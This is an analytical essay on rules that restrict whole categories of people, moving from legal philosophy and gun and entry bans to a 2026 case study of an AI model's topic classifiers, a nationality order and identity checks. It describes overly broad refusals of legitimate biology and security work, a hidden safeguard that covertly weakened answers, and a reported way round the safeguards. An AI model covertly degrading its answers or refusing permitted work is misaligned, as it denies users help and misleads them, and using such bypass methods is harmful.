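His argument applies only to people who need the restricted thing to defend themselves. It gives little support to a student whose question about viruses an AI company refuses to answer. A hospital's security team has a better claim if a model refuses to help while intruders are locking the hospital's files.

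### Every rule generalises

Frederick Schauer thought it was a mistake to object to generalisation as such. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad*, he said that when he buys a sports car, his insurer charges him for the risks that most sports-car owners take, even though he doesn't take them and could prove it. Most people accept this as a fact of life.

Judging people one at a time also requires generalising. The magazine cites a Humane Society report that pit bulls caused 20 of 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987, although only 1% of American dogs were pit bulls. On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely as another dog to kill someone, though almost no pit bull ever did. Owners want officials to judge each dog by its behaviour. But if a dog attacks a child-sized doll in a test, an official who concludes that it is dangerous has to assume that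 dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children, as Schauer noted in his book on profiling. A consular officer who distrusts an evasive applicant also relies on a belief about evasive people.

If all judgement generalises, an unfair rule must have some fault other than generalising. The correlation behind it may be weak or imaginary, as with the belief that gay men lack physical courage. Or it may rely on a trait that rule-makers shouldn't use even when the correlation is real. Schauer thought sex was such a trait. In his view, employers shouldn't act even on accurate statistics about women, because sex discrimination is wrong in itself.

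He also warned that people rely too heavily on traits they can see. After the September 11 attacks, he said, flight attendants who feared young Middle Eastern men had more reason to fear a paroled explosives expert who belonged to a militia and had paid cash for a one-way ticket, though nobody can recognise such a person by sight.

In *Regulation by generalization*, Schauer and Zeckhauser extended this defence to criminal law. They started from what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called evidentiary offences, acts the law bans because they suggest that a person has done something else wrong. In seventeenth-century England, for example, it was a crime to possess shipwrecked goods with their identifying marks removed. An honest owner might have painted over the marks, but usually a thief had done it.

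New York once had a similar law against selling magazines without covers. Shops returned the covers of unsold magazines for a refund and promised to destroy the remaining pages, so anyone selling a magazine without a cover was probably cheating the publisher. In 1961 the state's highest court struck the law down because sellers were presumed guilty under it without proof in each case.

Schauer and Zeckhauser thought the court was wrong. Suppose 99% of such sellers are cheats. Convicting all of them would punish some people who had cheated nobody, but criminal trials also punish some innocent people, because juries convict on proof that falls short of certainty. Schauer and Zeckhauser accepted that the risks add up. If a jury is also only 99% sure that the sale took place, there is nearly a 2% chance that the defendant did nothing really wrong. But they considered this more of the same kind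 of error, which a rule-maker should weigh against letting guilty people escape.

They also argued that a seller who knows the law has fair warning. He can stop selling magazines without covers and loses little by doing so. Similarly, an honest traveller who carries more than $10,000 across the US border only has to declare it.

This argument is much weaker for the categories in gun and immigration law. Warning a Yemeni nurse about an entry ban doesn't help her, because she can't change her nationality. The bookkeeper with an old forgery conviction can't undo it, and obeying the gun ban means going without a gun, not just filling in a form. It is also not true that 99% of the people in either category are dangerous.

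Schauer and Zeckhauser didn't claim that every such rule is wise. They thought heavier punishments might require more reliable signs of guilt. They also warned that wrongdoers can remove the sign and carry on. For example, if inspectors fined factories for broken windows because owners who neglect their windows also tend to neglect their machines, an owner could fix the windows and still neglect the machines.

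### The claim to be treated as an individual

Many people feel that you can wrong someone by applying a generalisation to them, even an accurate one. In *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Munch and Knudsen give the example of Parker, a head of admissions who rejects an applicant called Muhammad after a brief look at his CV. Parker takes the name as a sign that Muhammad belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate. It seems obvious that Parker has wronged Muhammad, but philosophers disagree about why.

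Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, explains that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. Parker could have learned far more from the CV in front of him than from a name. On this view, a rule-maker may use group statistics but may not ignore better evidence that is easy to get. Massachusetts failed this test when it retired Robert Murgia at 50, because it already had the results of his medical examination. An entry ban fails it when it bars a nurse who grew up in Germany regardless of her German records. But if an applicant's country has no usable records and she has no other evidence, an officer could refuse her because of her nationality and still treat her as an individual.

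Benjamin Eidelson thinks this definition turns a particular wrong into a general duty to be careful with evidence. His own account, in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, is based on the value of people shaping their own lives. He says that treating someone as an individual means taking due account of what her "self-defining choices" reveal about her. This doesn't rule out generalising, and he says it never requires anyone to ignore true and relevant facts. He developed the account partly to show that American courts are wrong to think respect for individuals forbids any use of race.

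On Eidelson's account, a rule-maker should consider what people have done with their lives and remember that they may act differently from others in their group. A forgery conviction and the thirty honest years that followed are both evidence of a person's choices, but a lifetime ban takes account only of the forgery. A nationality rule ignores an applicant's choices altogether if officers must apply it without looking at her work, associations or past conduct, though a rule that weighs nationality alongside those things can still take her choices into account.

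Munch and Knudsen object that someone can violate a person's autonomy, for instance by locking her up, while still treating her as an individual. They prefer to ask whether she is being treated as the right kind of agent, which can include being treated as a member of a group that acts together. That would help explain why it seems fairer to hold membership of an armed group against a visa applicant than birth in the area where the group operates. Beeghly, in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, doubts that any account of treating people as individuals can identify every wrongful stereotype and explain why each is wrong.

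American law gives people a stronger claim, but only for certain traits. Shin (2016), in *Treatment as an Individual and the Priority of Persons over Groups*, describes a 1978 case in which a Los Angeles employer made women pay more into its pension fund than men. Women live longer on average, so they would probably have drawn more from the fund. The Supreme Court still ruled against the employer, because not every woman lives longer than the average man. According to Shin, this protection applies to traits the law lists, such as race, religion and sex. An employer who refused to hire people from St Louis because he disliked them would probably not break any anti-discrimination law.

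### Must gun bans and entry bans stand or fall together?

In *Stop Banning Muslims, Stop Banning Guns*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians essay, Roderick Long accuses both American parties of inconsistency. Republicans tend to support Trump's travel ban and oppose gun control, while Democrats tend to do the reverse. Long argues that both policies restrict millions of peaceful people because a few members of a large group might turn violent. He concludes that both are unjust, and that nobody can consistently accept one and reject the other on principle. He also doubts that either works well, since most of the recent terrorists grew up in the US and criminals can buy guns on the black market.

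Both policies burden many harmless people because of a few, but so do airport searches. If that were enough to make a policy unjust, Long's argument would also show that airport searches are unjust. Otherwise, differences between the two policies could matter.

The most obvious difference is that an immigration ban usually takes far more from people than a gun ban does, because where someone lives affects her work, her safety and her family. A gun owner loses an object, while an immigrant may lose the chance to live with her husband or escape a war. But a tourist who can't visit the Grand Canyon loses much less than a woman who can't have a gun to defend herself against a violent husband.

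People also choose to buy guns, but nobody chooses where to be born. Choice matters partly because it lets people avoid the burden and partly because, on Eidelson's account, choices reveal something about who a person is. But choosing to own a gun is weak evidence of whether someone will commit murder. The law also doesn't consistently protect traits that people can't choose. As Shin points out, it forbids discrimination by religion, which people can change, but not by eye colour, which they can't. He thinks the law protects certain traits because of the lasting inequality attached to them.

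A broad ban is also harder to defend for immigrants than for guns because the alternatives differ. LaFollette noted that some people consider a dog an effective deterrent to burglars, and under a partial ban a homeowner might keep a shotgun. An immigrant may be able to move to another country, but that wouldn't let her join a husband who lives in the US. Instead of banning immigrants, governments can check each visa applicant before she arrives, whereas a background check on a gun buyer does nothing about the roughly 270 million guns that, by Huemer's figure, Americans already own.

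Entry bans can also carry more stigma than gun bans. Moreau says in *Faces of Inequality* that a country that refuses people from mainly Muslim countries because they are likely to be Muslim treats them differently on the basis of race or religion. Such a ban can make Muslims who already live in the country feel like suspects, although it doesn't restrict them. A handgun ban that applies to everyone doesn't single anyone out this way, even if some owners feel insulted. Bans on gun possession by people with a history of mental illness come closer to doing so.

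Finally, foreigners abroad, unlike gun owners, can't vote against the politicians who restrict them. That gives judges and officials a reason to examine entry bans more carefully. Some people draw the opposite conclusion, because they think a government owes more to its own citizens and may give less weight to foreigners' losses. But the government still has to give those losses some weight, and entry bans also hurt citizens who are waiting for a husband or wife.

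Given these differences, someone can oppose the travel ban and support a handgun ban without contradiction. Most of the differences make an entry ban harder to justify. But a common argument against the travel ban is that most of the people it excludes are harmless. Long is right that anyone who relies only on this argument can't consistently support a handgun ban, because most of the people it disarms are harmless too.

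### Conditions that several sides could accept

Most of these writers could agree that a rule-maker needs evidence that the category predicts harm. Schauer faulted rules based on bad data, LaFollette wanted good evidence before the state restricts even a minor liberty, and both accounts of individual treatment concern true and relevant information. An AI company that refuses all requests for exploit code should have some idea how often such requests lead to attacks.

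A rule-maker should also have no less burdensome way to get much the same protection. For handguns, LaFollette proposed letting people keep them but making owners pay for any harm done with them, even by a thief. Owners could insure themselves, as drivers do. He admitted that some would have to pay for other people's crimes, but he thought this was better than banning handguns or leaving them so easy to get. For airports, Schauer suggested that the alternative to ethnic profiling was usually to have all passengers arrive thirty minutes earlier so that guards could search everyone. Such a rule is more overinclusive than profiling, but it can be fairer because each passenger loses little and nobody is singled out.

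The third condition, a way for harmless people to win an exemption, is more controversial. It would let the bookkeeper show what she has done since her conviction, and it could help Huemer's threatened woman. But Schauer and Zeckhauser rejected it as a general requirement. Where the minimum driving age is sixteen, for example, a fifteen-year-old can't get a licence by proving that he is unusually responsible. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that the University of Connecticut had to let students who had recently moved to the state show that they were genuine residents and so qualified for lower fees. The Court abandoned this principle within two years because nearly every law classifies imprecisely. A compromise is to require exemptions only where the burden is heavy and lasting, which would include the bookkeeper's lifetime ban but not the fifteen-year-old's wait of a year or so. The exemption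 also has to be obtainable in practice, which the travel ban's waivers seldom were in their first months.

Some people would object even to a rule that meets all these conditions. Hunt and Long would still object to burdening peaceful people because of what others do, and Huemer would also want proof that a gun ban prevents many times more harm than it causes. Douglas Husak, one of the critics Schauer and Zeckhauser answer, thinks it is deeply unjust to convict someone of a crime merely because her conduct suggests she has done something else wrong. Others would find the conditions too strict. They believe a country may exclude foreigners for any reason it likes, so it doesn't owe the Yemeni nurse any evidence, a milder rule or a chance to make her case.

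## Whom have category restrictions on AI models shut out?

Restrictions by topic and by nationality both shut people out of the same AI model in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had offered to the public, but blocked the public from using it for most biology and security work. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop serving foreigners. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut the model off for everyone.

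### Which topics did Anthropic restrict?

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, to a small group of trusted organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with safety classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another).

Fable's classifiers check each user request along with everything else the model reads, such as attached files and search results. A user can therefore trigger a classifier with a document that somebody else wrote. If a classifier flags the exchange, an older and less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Developers who build Fable into their own software get a blocked request and a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take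 over.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company was no longer sure this was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests, and acknowledged that it was accepting "overly broad safeguards" to release the model sooner.

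The cyber classifiers stopped simple attempts at misuse. One outside tester sent Fable single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. Fable complied with none of them, even when the tester used 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards. More persistent attackers might do better. In a brief test, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general way round the safeguards.

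Legitimate users soon complained. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reported that when asked what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes disease), Fable handed the question to the weaker model. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company article, lists blocked requests about a CV, a shopping list and RNA data from sheep. One user said the word "cancer" alone set off the biology classifier. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The newsletter Understanding AI made the same complaint in the title of its article, *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

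The shopping list was misclassified, since it fell outside every category that Anthropic meant to restrict. The sheep researcher's request was within the area of biology that the company had decided to redirect, so only a narrower rule could help her.

A redirected user still gets an answer, so she loses only the difference between Fable's answer and the older model's. A student who wants to know what a prion is loses almost nothing, but a drug designer may lose much more. Anthropic said its own protein designers had sped up parts of their work about tenfold with Mythos 5, while designers elsewhere who chose Fable got answers from Opus 4.8.

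### How many people did the classifiers affect?

At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts every session in which a classifier fired at least once, whether or not the user was doing anything harmful, so it is not a false-positive rate and could overstate the number of mistakes. But nearly all of those sessions probably belonged to legitimate users, because bad actors are rare.

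The figure is also an average over everyone who used Fable, including people planning holidays or editing spreadsheets. Suppose that biologists account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and that those 20 are the only ones that fall back to the weaker model. The overall rate would be 2%, even though the rate for biologists is 100%. A company can therefore truthfully report that a restriction affects few sessions when it has shut an entire profession out of its best model.

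According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the same safeguards prevented several independent organisations from fully evaluating Fable, because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8.

Some testers also withheld their private questions because Anthropic newly required all customers of the two models to let it keep their requests and the answers for 30 days. The rule covered even business users who never set off a classifier. Anthropic wanted the records to spot attacks spread over many requests, and to find and correct false positives. In September 2026 it began letting eligible businesses use Fable without the rule while it prepared a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers.

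Earlier results suggest that the width of the category matters more than the technology. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of "constitutional classifiers" aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. They cut the success rate of artificially generated attempts to get round the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. A classifier can leave most biology students alone if it looks for help with weapons rather than for biology in general.

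### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable had a fourth restriction, which Anthropic at first hid from the people it affected. The company disclosed it in the model's 319-page safety document, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If someone asked for help with building the most advanced AI models, for example with the systems that train them or the chips they run on, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without switching to another model or showing a notice. Anthropic planned to weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or making small changes to its parameters.

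The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains the restriction by Anthropic's worry about speeding up other developers, who might build models as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but it thought a technical barrier would stop the companies most willing to break that rule.

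Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers reacted angrily to the limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought it would slow medical research that depends on AI.

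Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research. If the danger is that AI advances too quickly, a rule that exempts the leading company is underinclusive. Anthropic could answer that it fears developers with poor safeguards and that its own are good, but the restriction applied to anyone who asked for the same kind of help, whatever their safeguards, including a careful university laboratory.

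Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and nobody else was affected, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to at least 30% of their requests. The true share may have been smaller, because AI developers probably send more traffic than average.

Developments Today reports that all of Fable's fallbacks together affect 0.05% of queries, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure for sessions. If 4% of sessions had one fallback each and a session averaged 20 queries, about 0.2% of queries would fall back, four times the reported rate. The 0.05% is much closer to Anthropic's estimate for the AI development safeguard and may describe only that safeguard.

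Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. It now openly sends requests flagged as advanced AI development to an Opus model, as it does with those about biology and security. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation for the secrecy in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. If a safeguard is visible, an attacker can reword a request until the notice stops appearing, so the classifier also has to cover nearby wordings, including some from harmless users. A hidden classifier can be narrower and produce very few false positives, because attackers can't tell which wording worked.

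A hidden false positive is much worse than a visible one, which is a good reason to prefer the visible version of Anthropic's safeguard even if it stops more people. A researcher who sees a notice can complain, rephrase her question or use another company's model. If she unknowingly gets a weakened answer, she may spend a month on bad code or drop an idea that would have worked. She also can't report the mistake, so Anthropic would have had trouble finding out how narrow its safeguard was. Willison went further and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

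### The order against foreign nationals

On the evening of Friday 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, in the US or abroad, from both models. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order. The order was an export control, a type of rule that governments use to keep sensitive technology from foreign countries or people.

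The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models remained available.

An entry ban doesn't grow in this way, because a border officer can check a traveller's nationality in seconds from a passport. An AI company usually sees only an email address, a payment card and the rough location of a computer, none of which shows citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed a French engineer working in Ohio and wrongly stopped an American on holiday in Paris.

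The company also risked much more by serving a foreigner, which would break a national security order, than by cutting off an American, which would lose it some business and annoy a customer. When a company can't check who belongs to a forbidden category, and faces serious penalties for serving anyone who does, its safest choice is to refuse everyone who can't prove that they are outside it. On 12 June no customer could prove this, so the safest choice was to refuse them all.

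A restriction on a category whose membership nobody can check tends to become a total ban, even when the category is small. Suppose a government ordered an AI company to stop serving convicted fraudsters immediately or face a heavy fine, and the company had no access to criminal records. Hardly any of its customers would be fraudsters, but it would have to choose between breaking the law and closing. More notice would help by giving the company time to collect documents, and so would a rule that forgave honest mistakes.

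The partial return of the models fits this explanation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable and is more dangerous if misused, but it came back first because the government and the company can check a short list of known organisations far more easily than hundreds of millions of users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

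The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their business customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. A company that already had such controls could comply with the next order without shutting out its American customers, but it would still have to shut out all harmless foreign nationals.

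### Did the order fit the danger?

The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It later said that Amazon researchers had found the method and used it to make Fable identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

There is a reasonable argument for acting quickly on such a report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that Fable has the same abilities, which only safeguards keep the public from using. When somebody first gets past those safeguards, officials can't be sure how much further an attacker could go, and a short suspension would give them time to find out.

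A method of getting round Fable's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal, whom the order left free to use the model. The existence of such a method is a reason to suspend the model for everyone or to fix the safeguards, but it doesn't explain a rule about nationality. On paper, the rule was underinclusive because it left out American criminals, and overinclusive because it covered every foreign student and shopkeeper who used Fable. In practice, the shutdown cut off American criminals along with every legitimate user.

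Anthropic also denied that the reported method was dangerous. It repeated the tests and found that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, a bad actor who lost access to Fable could have used another model that evening, and the order prevented almost none of the harm that prompted it.

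Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. However, it said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. Results from weaker models can show that this use of the method was harmless, but they can't rule out that someone might have extended it to abilities that only Fable has. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities.

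Anthropic said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected to withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people over one narrow weakness, saying that the same standard applied to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet make a model that nobody can trick. A government that shares that doubt needs a way to decide which weaknesses are serious. Anthropic has proposed scoring them by how much new ability they give an attacker, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. The first criterion tests for substitution, so a weakness would score low on it if people could get the same help from other widely available tools.

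The organisations with the best claim to an exception also lost access. Anthropic had given them Mythos 5 so that they could find and repair flaws in widely used software, and they had already passed some form of vetting. None of them regained access for two weeks, and any flaws they would have repaired in that time stayed open longer.

### Excluding companies by their owners

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it doesn't offer its models, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates. Before then, a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in another country. Anthropic worried that such owners could be forced to share data with their governments or could use Claude to advance rival models and military work.

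Ownership is a better category than nationality in one respect, because a provider can ask a business customer who owns it and check the answer against public registers, without asking about its staff. A Chinese engineer at a German car maker can keep using Claude at work. An ownership rule is also much less likely to grow into a total ban, since most customers aren't owned by anyone in an excluded place and can show it.

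Ownership is still a proxy, however. A Singaporean firm that schedules deliveries for its Chinese parent company loses access although it has nothing to do with weapons or AI research. A firm that is 49% Chinese-owned falls below the threshold, even if the Chinese shareholder makes the decisions. Owners can also hide behind layers of holding companies, and a military contractor is more likely to go to that trouble than an ordinary business. The number of harmless employees who lost access is hard to estimate, because a company that no longer qualifies may stop applying.

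### What it cost to bring Fable back

Fable returned on 1 July with a stricter cyber classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The IT news site it-daily reported many false positives in legitimate programming and found Fable hard to use for some technical security work.

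Anthropic designed its classifiers to make some of these mistakes. The company divides requests into harmless ones, harmful ones, such as a request to build a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that clearly concern security but might be defensive. It blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests and, as a safety margin, also blocks requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

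Blocking a margin of harmless requests around the dangerous ones protects against both attackers and the classifier's own errors. Many tricks for getting round a classifier unblock only one or two requests close to the boundary. If everything near the boundary is harmless, the attacker gains nothing of value and has to cross the whole margin to reach anything dangerous. But the margin also blocks programmers whose innocent questions fall inside it.

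According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' method unblocked only routine defensive work that was unlikely to be dangerous and that other models would do for anyone. The new classifier therefore prevented very little direct harm, while it made Fable worse for an unknown number of programmers. Judged only on those two effects, the classifier did more harm than good.

The stricter classifier looks better given that the alternative in late June was no Fable at all. A programmer is better off having some debugging requests redirected to Opus 4.8 than having to use it for everything. The classifier may also make it harder to extend the method into something worse. But the government had shut the model down over a small weakness, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to block too much, and no official would have blamed it for stopping a few thousand harmless debugging sessions.

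### Narrowing the biology rule

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It also confirmed that it had deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked.

Anthropic's reason was that dangerous and useful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic's own tests suggested that Fable could give a malicious user abilities he couldn't find elsewhere. The company also expected skilled attackers, including those working for governments, to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

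Anthropic said that a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Compared with waiting, its decision to release without one did biologists little harm, since they wouldn't have had Fable in June either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. The decision is harder to defend if Anthropic could have started on the precise classifier earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether it had the staff or the knowledge to do so.

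To narrow the classifier, Anthropic first rewrote its rules for what to flag and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. Most of the work went into describing the category better. As a result, Fable will now interpret a patient's lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with more clinical questions.

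Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it gave the number as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, uses the same number for how much less often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the second, narrower claim is the accurate one, a working biologist may have noticed much less improvement than a patient or a student did.

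Anthropic counts a flagged request as a false positive only if it falls outside the topics the classifier is meant to restrict, which include virology, toxicology and molecular design. When a vaccine researcher asks about a virus and Fable hands the question to a weaker model, Anthropic counts that as the system working correctly, even though she is a legitimate user, so the company could reduce its false positive rate to zero without helping her.

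### Who is still shut out?

Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, has a more precise cyber classifier and a more permissive rule. Users can now ask it to find vulnerabilities in software, though not to write programs that exploit them. Anthropic expects users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards. Those safeguards used the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced in July, so interventions may have fallen by less since the original launch.

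Part of the 60% comes from letting people look for vulnerabilities, which was forbidden before. Criminals can do this too, so Anthropic has in effect accepted slightly more risk in return for a much lighter burden. Its tests in June had suggested that the added risk may be small, at least for simple flaws, because weaker models could find those too.

The table shows where the boundaries lay at the time, based on that announcement and Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

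| Field | Fable 5.1 will usually help with | An Opus model answers instead |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Finding vulnerabilities in software | Writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised test attacks), scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities |
| Biology | Lab results, symptoms, education, many clinical questions | Much of virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design |
| AI development | Most AI research and programming | A narrow set of tasks, such as building the systems that train the largest models or designing AI chips |

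A security tester hired by an online shop can ask Fable 5.1 to look for a flaw in the shop's login page. If she then asks for a program that exploits the flaw, so that she can prove to the shop that it matters, her request falls back to Opus 4.8, which has its own cyber safeguards and may also refuse. Anthropic's help page warns users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks.

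Professional biologists have gained the least from the changes. Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5.1 for biological research or drug development. Its verification programme gives vetted scientists access to Mythos 5.1, but in September the programme had only just enrolled its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

Anthropic charges Fable users for requests that its biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and it limits the charge to these three areas, where it says false positives are rarest. It doesn't charge for such blocks in security, where mistakes are more common. But even if the classifier correctly identifies a vaccine researcher's question as virology, the researcher pays for the blocked request and then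 pays again for the answer from Opus.

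## What do identity checks change?

A security tester and a criminal can send identical requests, so a provider that wants to help only the tester needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity. Banks have long checked the identity of new customers, a practice called know-your-customer (KYC), and AI companies have begun to do the same. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme that relaxes some cybersecurity safeguards for people who prove who they are.

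### What can a check establish?

A provider might want to know whether a real person is behind an account, which person it is, what job or qualifications they have, and what they intend to do. Documents are much better evidence for some of these than for others.

| What the provider wants to know | Typical evidence | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | A live selfie that matches a photo ID | Good |
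| Which person? | A passport or other government ID | Good |
| What role or credential do they have? | Company registration, proof of employment, a professional certificate | Fair, but it may not cover the job in hand |
| What do they intend? | A stated plan, a signed promise, a past record | Weak |

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check, which usually takes under five minutes. Some impostors will get past any check of this kind with forged or stolen documents.

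KYC usually also involves searching official lists for the person's name. Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology, reports that OpenAI has used Persona to compare new users with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. A match is a reason for suspicion, but most criminals aren't on any such list, so a clean result is weak evidence that someone is harmless.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations that apply to the company's cyber programme go through a "Know Your Business" check with Persona, and OpenAI then assesses their eligibility and suitability. This can confirm that a security firm exists, but not that an online shop has agreed to the attack that one of the firm's testers is planning.

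OpenAI tries to learn organisations' intentions by asking how they plan to use the programme, and it makes their answers part of the contract. A criminal can lie, although a false answer would presumably make it easier for OpenAI to end his contract. A tester who has privately reported fifty flaws to the companies affected has given better evidence of her intentions than any document could.

An ID is therefore useful only if it bears on what the provider is unsure about. Under a policy set to begin on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may require a small group of users whose accounts it has flagged but not banned to submit an ID and a selfie to appeal (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)). A passport can settle whether a user is a child, but if Anthropic suspects him of planning a break-in, the passport only identifies him.

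### What a name is good for

Identity checks can reduce misuse even when nobody knows what a user intends. Records that let the police trace a crime to an account can deter some bad actors, and should deter more if the account has a verified name. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, expects basic identity checks to serve mainly as a deterrent and a record for investigators, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user.

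Identity checks also make bans harder to evade. A banned user can normally come back with a new email address, but if the provider has verified his identity, he has to borrow or steal someone else's. This lets the provider give a chance to applicants it is unsure about, because it can permanently remove any who prove dangerous. However, a harmless person banned by mistake can't open a new account either.

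In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) doubts that investigators need identity checks. In September 2026 a hacker stole data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms. The security company CrowdStrike worked out who he might be from files he had left open on the internet, including his conversations with AI models. Avis concludes that a register of AI users would have done no better.

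One careless hacker is weak evidence about careful ones, the people a register would help to find. But the case does show another limit of identity checks. A check might have denied him the commercial models he used, such as Anthropic's, but he would still have had his main tool, an open-source program called ARTEX.

### How OpenAI verifies an individual

OpenAI now calls its cyber programme Daybreak. Suppose a freelance security tester wants to join. She must be at least 18 and pay for an eligible ChatGPT plan. OpenAI then takes her through these steps:

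1. She turns on Advanced Account Security, a setting that replaces her password with passkeys, which are cryptographic credentials stored on a device. She needs two ways to sign in, and at least one must be a physical security key, a small gadget that she plugs into her computer or taps on her phone.
2. She saves a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs her out of every device. If she later loses all her sign-in methods and recovery keys, she may never get the account back.
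3. She verifies her identity through Persona. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, KYC checks and other signals of trust, such as the health of her device.
4. She chooses which physical key she will use for Daybreak.
5. OpenAI decides. It considers her identity, the risks, her planned use and how much she could do to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

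After Persona ties an account to a tester, the physical key protects that account from theft, but it doesn't verify her identity. A thief who took over the account would get the relaxed safeguards, and whatever he did would be recorded under her name. The key protects against this because he can't copy the credential inside it the way he could steal a password she typed into a fake website.

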